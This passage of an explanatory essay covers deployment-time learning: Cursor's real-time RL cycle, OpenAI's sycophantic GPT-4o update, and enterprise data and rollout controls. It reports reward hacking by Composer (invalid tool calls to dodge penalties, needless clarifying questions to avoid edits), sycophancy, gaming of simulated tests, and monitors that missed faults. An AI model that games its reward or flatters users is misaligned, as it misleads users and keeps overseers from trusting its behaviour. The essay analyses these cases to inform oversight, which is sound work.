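Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion could earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

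0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes its reward will show nothing when *p* is lower.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the model itself. Let π_θ(*a* | *s*) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *R* be the reward. The average reward *J* then rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

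∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and E for an average over the actions the model takes. Training makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The average in that formula covers the actions the model takes with its current weights. Once an update changes the weights, the old sessions come from a slightly different model.

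Suppose Composer often rewrites a whole file when a user wants a small fix, and users undo the rewrites. One update makes rewrites rarer. If Cursor kept training on the same old sessions, rewrites would become rarer still, until Composer avoided them even when users needed them. Fresh sessions would show that Composer now made few rewrites and that users kept most of them.

According to Jackson and colleagues, a short cycle keeps Composer's data fully or almost fully "on-policy," meaning that it comes from the current model. Users' reactions are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of them, and data from older versions of the model would make learning even harder.

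Cursor therefore has to release each version to train the next, which puts more pressure on it to release early than the competition Patel described does.

### The five-hour cycle

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights, rather than a small adapter. Next it tests whether the new checkpoint does anything significantly worse than before. If not, Cursor releases the checkpoint and begins again.

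At this pace, Cursor could release nearly five versions a day, or more than 400 between quarterly inspections.

Delivering the weights takes very little of the five hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks explained the method in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte, but one training step leaves many of the weights unchanged. By sending only the differences, the two firms can cut the transfer to about a twentieth of that size. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2 at Cursor, said that real-time RL uses the same technology.

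The tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, the median task has a 390-character description and requires changes to 181 lines of code. Other tests check whether the model follows instructions, copes with ambiguous requests, and leaves files alone when a user has only asked a question. These tests measure how well the model assists with coding, so a model that had become more willing to turn off a security check to get a program running might still pass all of them.

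A private test can also leak into training. Lee Robinson of Cursor told a conference in mid-2026 that the company kept the code behind CursorBench out of its training data (Robinson 2026, *Recursive Model Improvement*). But in July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of that code had accidentally gone into the new model's training. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for future models. Grok 4.5 was a separate model from Composer, but the same mistake in Composer's five-hour cycle would have weakened one of the cycle's main safeguards.

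### How much Composer improved

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare different versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. It ran them in Auto, a setting where Cursor chooses the model for the user.

| Measure | Change | What else could cause such a change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% | The agent attempts fewer risky edits. |
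| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Unhappy users give up without replying. |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | The agent does less work before it answers. |

These results are good evidence that training on users' reactions changed how the product performed for real users. If ten in every hundred exchanges had previously drawn a complaint, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would bring that to about 9.7. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, although it would mean many fewer complaints over millions of sessions.

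We can't tell from the results how fast Composer was improving, because Cursor didn't publish how many cycles the gains took. The gain in lasting edits averaged roughly 0.1 percent a cycle if it took 20 cycles (about four days), but closer to 0.01 percent if it took 200 (about six weeks). Even a known rate would be hard to project forward, since improvement usually slows with experience.

Cursor's named releases show much larger improvements. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives CursorBench scores of 38.0, 44.2 and 61.3 percent for Composer 1, 1.5 and 2. To make Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 36.0 percent, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The 17-point rise from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 is clearly a bigger change than anything in the A/B tests, although a benchmark score isn't directly comparable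 with the share of edits that last.

Tab's results have a similar limitation to Composer's, though they look bigger. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when to show nothing, which is a narrow skill, though useful to a programmer who dislikes interruptions.

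### Why real use is a slow teacher

Cassano described real-time RL as currently "pretty inefficient". To train each version on data from that same version, Cursor has to wait for users to try it, and expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. In simulated training, Cursor can keep the chips busy by accepting data from slightly older versions.

In simulation, Dzhulgakov explained, a developer can also have a model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt. If the user is unhappy, the cause might be a poor answer, a very hard task or a vague request, and the developer can't tell which without many more sessions.

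Real-time RL also can't build a model from scratch, because programmers won't use a bad agent and so won't give it any feedback. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation. Dzhulgakov called the real-time stage the "cherry on top," though Cassano hoped it would one day play a bigger role.

The cycle may also get longer as agents improve. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but future agents might work for several hours before returning to the user. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished job. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle for now but would later have to lengthen it.

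### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer twice learned to protect its reward without doing what users wanted, which is called reward hacking. Both cases developed in the version that users had.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. This could happen because the policy gradient made real attempts that failed less likely, while invalid calls carried no penalty. Over many updates, invalid calls could become more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures, but it hasn't explained how it noticed the invalid calls.

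The second case was harder to recognize because good programmers also ask questions when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wanted some of these questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from replacing edits with them. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

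The simplified Tab reward shows why this kind of mistake is easy to make. Showing nothing earns zero, which beats a suggestion the user will probably reject. That's right for autocomplete, where an unwanted suggestion is a nuisance. But an agent with the same incentive would avoid hard tasks, which are often the ones users most want to hand over.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor argues that real-time RL gives models more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that finds a shortcut gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so an attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report," as Jackson and colleagues put it.

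Cursor's experience with simulated training somewhat supports this argument. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code's design from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed special monitoring agents to find such tricks because the scores looked fine. Cassano also said the model could sometimes detect that it was in a simulated environment and would then try tricks to raise its reward. Training on real sessions avoids that particular problem.

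But users' reactions didn't correct either hack in real-time RL. Cursor built the reward from those reactions, and that reward encouraged the broken calls and needless questions. Cursor's staff had to find the fault and rewrite the rules. In the meantime, users received the faulty behavior, whereas a failed experiment in simulation would have wasted only computing time. Cursor hasn't published how many users were affected or for how long.

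Cursor's argument also covers only faults that users can see and dislike. A programmer who asks for code and gets another question will notice at once. If the code works but has a security hole, the programmer may keep it, and the model will earn a reward for an edit that lasted. Users can also reward a fault they enjoy, as happened with a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. If our bookkeeping agent earned rewards for entries that the accountant left unchanged, it might learn to put doubtful bills in a large miscellaneous account that nobody checks until the audit.

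### After SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor has published no newer measurements of real-time RL. It attributes Composer 2.5's improvements to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, and written hints at the points where the model went wrong. Robinson described a slower way to use feedback, in which Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to help design new evaluations and training problems for the next model.

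In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the purchase was complete. By then, the two companies had trained Grok 4.5 together, using data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it showing how programmers and agents work together. This training pooled more data from users than one five-hour cycle does, and the resulting model was meant for general office work as well as coding. But what the model learned reached users in an ordinary named release.

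Neither Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, nor its *Présentation de Grok 4.7*, from September, mentions real-time RL. At the end of November, the Cursor product became Grok Build and kept its agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a rebuilt agent architecture that can run work in parallel. Elon Musk's plan for Grok 4.8 was conventional, with a separate stage of reinforcement learning before a limited rollout (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*). The five-hour cycle may still be running for smaller models, but there is no public evidence that it has become the main way the company improves its AI.

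The sale also raised questions about whose data a developer may pool. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported in October on an internal inquiry that began with a concern among Cursor's engineers before the purchase closed. An inquiry doesn't prove that confidential data was misused, but customers who worry about misuse may refuse to share their sessions, leaving the developer with less to learn from.

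### Fast delivery of small improvements

Cursor's method shows that pooled learning across a fleet already works in a commercial product, and that updates can reach users within hours. Other developers can copy it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code completion, which fully deploys a newly trained model only if an A/B test shows that users accept more of its suggestions.

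Cursor's example supports the reach and pooling steps of the argument for a sudden jump, but not sudden arrival. Cursor applied the method to autocomplete before applying it to an agent, and the agent's published gains were a few percent in a field where feedback is unusually quick. The company is also considering versions of Composer for particular organizations, so some of the learning would be shared less widely.

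The evidence on the notice step is mixed. Cursor tests every checkpoint before release and caught both known hacks, but only after the hacks had developed in a product people were using. If researchers found a way for the model to learn far more from each session, the same system could deliver much larger changes just as quickly. Cursor would then have a few hours to find any new danger, with tests it designed to find bad code.

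## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or unhelpful, sycophancy.

This was a conventional update, not a case of an agent learning by itself. OpenAI's staff chose the data and rewards, trained a new version, tested it and decided to release it. Its weights stayed fixed while people used it. But some of the training used users' reactions, and OpenAI released the new version to everyone almost at once, so the update is evidence about two steps of the argument for a sudden jump, reach and notice.

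### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update. |
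| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. Users begin to complain right away. |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | OpenAI watches early use and feedback. By Sunday it is clear that something is wrong, and late that night the company changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |

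In one of the funnier complaints, a user had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other complaints were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. According to OpenAI, the model also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

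OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the company withdrew the update, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new weights reached them far faster than the memory features did. Users didn't have to turn anything on, and OpenAI, which expected the change to be subtle, hadn't announced it in advance.

### How approval outweighed restraint

In the last stage of GPT-4o's training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The relative weight of each signal affected how the finished model behaved.

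The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

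OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but a simplified example shows how this could happen. Let *P* be the score from the primary signal, *U* the score from users' clicks, and *w* the share of the total that depends on clicks:

*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | *P* | *U* | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
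|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Praises the plan | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The honest answer always scores higher on the primary signal, but that signal counts for less as *w* rises. Once *w* passes 0.2, praise has the higher total score, and training starts to push the model toward it. A small change in *w* near 0.2 could therefore change the model's behavior a great deal.

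The same reasoning explains how several changes that look harmless could together cause a fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If the honest answer starts with a lead of 0.10 and each of three changes reduces it by 0.04, the honest answer is still ahead by 0.02 after any two changes but behind by 0.02 after all three. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

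OpenAI at first blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A user may enjoy hearing that a plan is brilliant and click thumbs-up, which goes into the training data. If the user regrets the plan six months later, that probably never gets recorded there.

Memory had a smaller and less certain role. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. OpenAI didn't explain how memory had this effect, but one possibility is that a chatbot is less likely to criticize someone's novel if it remembers how proud they are of it.

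### What the checks found before release

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk and had published guidelines against flattery by its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

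OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, and the company then tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on a small number of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new reward signal had trained the model to improve on similar measures, so if HH had learned to win approval through flattery, it would do well in the trial too. Any staged rollout has this weakness. OpenAI began with a small group, but it widened the release based on measures that flattery could raise.

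Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk with the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check." Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

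OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust those users, because by April 2025 it had come to treat how often people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

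### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behavior problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, based on testers' judgment even when live trials looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes might help but a full solution would require larger changes in how developers train models.

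OpenAI's next major model was less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

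That is a large improvement, and the live results make it more convincing. But if the scoring system misses a subtle kind of flattery, training won't discourage it and tests that use the same scoring won't detect it.

OpenAI also used its new tests on smaller updates. When users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, the company made it warmer and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

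### Whether people would notice a quieter fault

The April episode supports both sides of the argument about a sudden jump in danger. A flawed update passed the checks meant to stop it and reached a huge user base in about a day. But users immediately noticed that ChatGPT was overdoing the praise, which most could see without any expertise. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

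The version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, known as GG, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with it. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions, but acknowledges that these have less effect than further training. GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months, until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

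Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a stream of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to one version of the model, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. But GG drew far less public outcry than HH, and OpenAI took months to understand the more serious problem.

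Users may also be poor judges of flattery when it is less obvious. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes research that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People answering the same requests approved of the writer's behavior 39 percent of the time, and the models' approval rate was 49 percentage points higher. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

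ChatGPT's users behaved similarly outside the laboratory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained of losing the rapport they had built with the old model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, users protested again, Fortune (2026) reported, although only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. A developer that relied on complaints would have concluded that GPT-5, the less flattering model, was the faulty one.

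Average scores can also hide high rates of sycophancy on particular subjects. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in only 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

Another example suggests how long a subtle fault can last. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase didn't seem alarming. OpenAI traced the habit to its source only after GPT-5.4 made it more obvious in early 2026. The source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses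 but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI had applied the reward only in Nerdy conversations, but the habit spread to other conversations. Some of the model's goblin-filled answers also ended up in later training data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If our bookkeeping agent became slightly too willing to accept a manager's explanation for a missing receipt, the change would be harder to notice, because there would be no odd word to search for and the manager would have no reason to complain.

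OpenAI now has a better chance of finding such faults before release. It announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started replaying real conversations through new models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a past conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders then look for known faults, and a separate audit searches for unfamiliar ones.

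Replaying conversations would probably have exposed HH, whose flattery appeared in ordinary chats, if someone had told the graders to count flattery as a fault. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have revealed a new kind of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, which they call calculator hacking, before that model's release. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

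Infrequent releases also made the April fault easier to trace. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so its staff knew at once which version to suspect and could restore an earlier one. Finding the faulty version would probably be harder if a company released a new one every few hours, as Cursor has done.

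## Learning agents inside companies that keep their data separate

Cursor and OpenAI both trained shared models on how users reacted to them. Large companies usually buy AI under contracts that forbid such training without their consent. Their agents can still learn, but what an agent learns at one company doesn't pass directly to agents at another. Many companies also test a new version for months before adopting it. These contracts and tests could slow both the pooling of what agents learn and the spread of new versions.

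### What the contracts promise

Many customers connect their own software to a model through an API. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in. It makes the same default promise for the business versions of ChatGPT, and adds that a custom model belongs to one customer and nobody else may use it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services," which covers both what the customer sends and Claude's replies. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have made similar promises to business customers for several years.

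These promises have exceptions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, in which customers can choose to let Anthropic train on their data. The terms also allow Anthropic to fine-tune a model on a customer's material solely for that customer's use. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

Businesses also get more control over memory than individual users do. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, a ChatGPT Business user's memories belong to one account, and the user can't transfer them, even to a colleague. The workspace's owner can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes what ChatGPT has saved. ChatGPT Enterprise keeps chats until users delete them, but an owner can set a limit of 90 days or more, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025). A shorter limit leaves ChatGPT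 with fewer past chats to draw on, so the firm gives up some learning for privacy.

Under the strictest option, zero data retention, the developer doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's replies. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, but not for stored conversations, hosted agents, searchable document stores or fine-tuning jobs. An agent needs something like these to remember its work, so customers that want OpenAI to store nothing have to keep the agent's memory on their own systems.

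### A dispute over thirty days of storage

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a new condition on data retention. Under the default rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps requests and replies for at least 30 days, which ruled out zero retention for its strongest models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, where each task looks harmless alone. A system that checks one request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training.

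Many customers refused anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. An essay from Pathways AI claims that most enterprises didn't use Fable, even though it was much more capable than what they had. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention while it finished an alternative. OpenAI had already previewed a similar system in August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

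Anthropic's alternative reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems search them for suspicious patterns and alert the customer's security team. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. An attack on one bank therefore doesn't directly improve the classifier that protects the next, so keeping customers' data separate slows the sharing of safety lessons as well as other learning.

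The dispute is good evidence that concerns about data can limit how widely a model is used. Large firms went without the best available model because of how long its developer stored their data, though only for a few months. Some would presumably hesitate longer over an agent that modifies itself.

### How an agent can learn behind the wall

Text memory is the easiest kind of learning to keep separate, since each customer's notes can have their own store. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* describes an agent that a company's employees share in Slack, a workplace chat program. What the agent learns in a public channel is available across that company's workspace, while Anthropic stores each private channel's memory separately. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes shared agents that have memory and that employees can correct in conversation. OpenAI's accountants built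 one that prepares journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations for the month-end close. If our distributor had such an agent, one accountant's correction about product samples could help every colleague who used it.

Besides a private adapter, a developer could give a firm its own full copy of the model and update all the weights.

| Form of learning | What the customer can do with it | Effect on running costs |
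|---|---|---|
| Text memory | Read it, edit it, delete it or move it to another provider's model | Small, though notes take up room in the context window |
| Adapter | Turn it off or replace it, but only use it with the model it was trained for | Modest, because many customers share the main weights |
| Full copy of the weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Large, unless the customer keeps the copy very busy |

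A company can restrict access to an agent's notes more easily than to information in its weights. An administrator can stop the agent in the sales channel from opening payroll notes. But if training has put payroll figures into the weights, anyone who uses those weights might be able to extract them. Pathways AI therefore expects large companies to have separate learning agents for teams and departments, each limited to what its own team or department may see.

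Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) predicts thousands and eventually millions of specialized models. It argues that continual learning is riskier for models with broader knowledge, because any update to a general model might damage something unrelated. A model that handles only insurance claims has less unrelated knowledge to damage. Baseten considers the problem essentially solved for narrow, repetitive tasks such as summarizing documents. It thinks learning like an employee is much harder, because a manager may give an instruction once and expect the agent to follow it from then on. Baseten sells the infrastructure for running many models, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the July comparison of learning methods also found that updates to one kind of knowledge can damage another.

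### Why separate copies cost more to run

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. That takes about as long for one user as for a thousand, and the arithmetic for any one user is quick by comparison. Developers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves them all.

Let *M* be the time it takes to read the weights once, *c* the time for the arithmetic on one token, and *B* the number of responses that the chips are writing at once. Since reading and arithmetic can overlap, the chip time per token is roughly

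max(*M*/*B*, *c*)

When *B* is small, reading takes up most of the time, and doubling *B* halves the cost. Once *B* reaches *M*/*c*, the chips are fully occupied with arithmetic, and adding users no longer lowers the cost. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that *M*/*c* is above 2,400 for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

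All requests in a batch have to use the same weights, so a firm with its own copy of a model can batch only its own requests. If the model is like DeepSeek V3 and the firm has 240 agents writing at once, each token takes about ten times as much chip time as in a full batch. Patel estimates that for a single person with a private copy, the increase might be more than a hundredfold. Scaling up from the 240-agent case would give 2,400, but DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so a lone request doesn't have to read all of them.

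Adapters avoid most of this loss. Requests from many firms can go through the main weights in one batch, and the software then applies each firm's small adapter to its own requests. If an adapter can hold what an agent needs to learn at a firm, even a bakery could have an agent with private weights. If not, Patel's estimate implies that only organizations with thousands of responses in progress at any moment could run one efficiently. Learning in the weights would then start with large employers, whose agents may also have access to more money and more sensitive systems.

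### Who gains from lock-in

Patel points out that switching between AI models currently takes almost no effort. A programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning a company's work, switching providers would be like firing an experienced employee and training a replacement, so the company's current provider could charge much more.

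Notes can have a similar effect. *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*, by alphasignalai, reports the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that the more Claude Tag learns about how a company works, the harder it is for the company to leave. But notes are portable in principle. Pathways AI observes that many businesses combine models from several developers to cover one another's weaknesses. These businesses can use one store of notes with all their models. To put the same experience into the weights, each developer would have to train its own model on it, and someone would have to pay for the training each time. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer text memory for longer, even if learning in the weights works better.

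Developers promise not to train on business data, but Patel expects them to press customers to allow it. They might offer discounts to companies that share their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, or refuse to sell their best models to companies that don't. The dispute over Fable 5 partly tested the second tactic, and the customers won. But Anthropic was asking them to accept a risk for the sake of safety monitoring. A lower price and an agent that visibly improves every week would be more tempting, and customers could accept that offer under existing opt-ins.

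### One change, from proposal to reversal

A company can let an agent improve without letting it alter itself freely. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes an example from November in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents. Foundry connects traces, which are records of what an agent did on real jobs, with experts' annotations and evaluation results. An optimizer uses these to propose and rank changes to the agent's instructions, skills or model. The optimizer and the training options are still in preview.

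Suppose a large distributor runs its bookkeeping agent this way and has its own rules for approving changes. The agent uses one fixed, dated version of the model and one saved set of instructions. The traces show that it often records a supplier's credit note as a new invoice, so the firm appears to owe money when it is due a refund. An accountant marks forty of these errors. The optimizer proposes an extra line in the instructions, a new skill document and a switch to a different model, and ranks the skill document first.

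The firm's staff then test the new skill on several hundred old transactions, including many that the agent already handled correctly, to check that the change doesn't make it treat ordinary invoices as refunds. If the results are good, the head of finance approves a staged rollout, starting with 5 percent of incoming documents. If errors rise at any stage, the firm goes back to the previous version.

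A stage that is too short can miss rare errors. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 documents a day and the new skill causes a serious error in one of every thousand. A trial on 5 percent of them covers 500 documents on the first day, and the chance that the error occurs at least once is about 39 percent (1 − 0.999^500). After a week, it is 97 percent. An accountant still has to notice the error, and some mistakes take months to show. Going back to the old version also doesn't recover payments the agent has already made or remove notes it wrote while it was faulty.

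Pinning can keep a company on an old model for a long time. In November 2026, OpenAI still listed versions of GPT-4.1 and o3 dated April 2025 among the models available to API customers. Pathways AI reports that many enterprises had approved something like GPT-5.3 but nothing newer, because their audits took so long. If a developer solved on-the-job learning, these firms would be among the last to use it and could first see what happened to everyone else.

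### The update that went to everyone

The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024 shows how much damage an update can do without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it often sends customers small files that help the software recognize new kinds of attack. One of these files made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data when it had only twenty. Windows crashed, and on many computers it crashed again at every restart.

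CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had already failed, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike checked the file before sending it, but the checking program also had a fault and approved it. The company released new versions of its main software gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the small files to all customers at once, including those who had stayed on an older version. Afterward, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers control over when to install them.

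A business that pins its agent's weights could make the same mistake, because the agent's behavior also depends on its notes, skills and any instructions from the vendor. If the vendor can update a shared library of skills overnight, a model that the firm tested carefully may start acting on untested advice. The resulting fault might also take much longer to find than a crashed computer.

### Where the brakes do not reach

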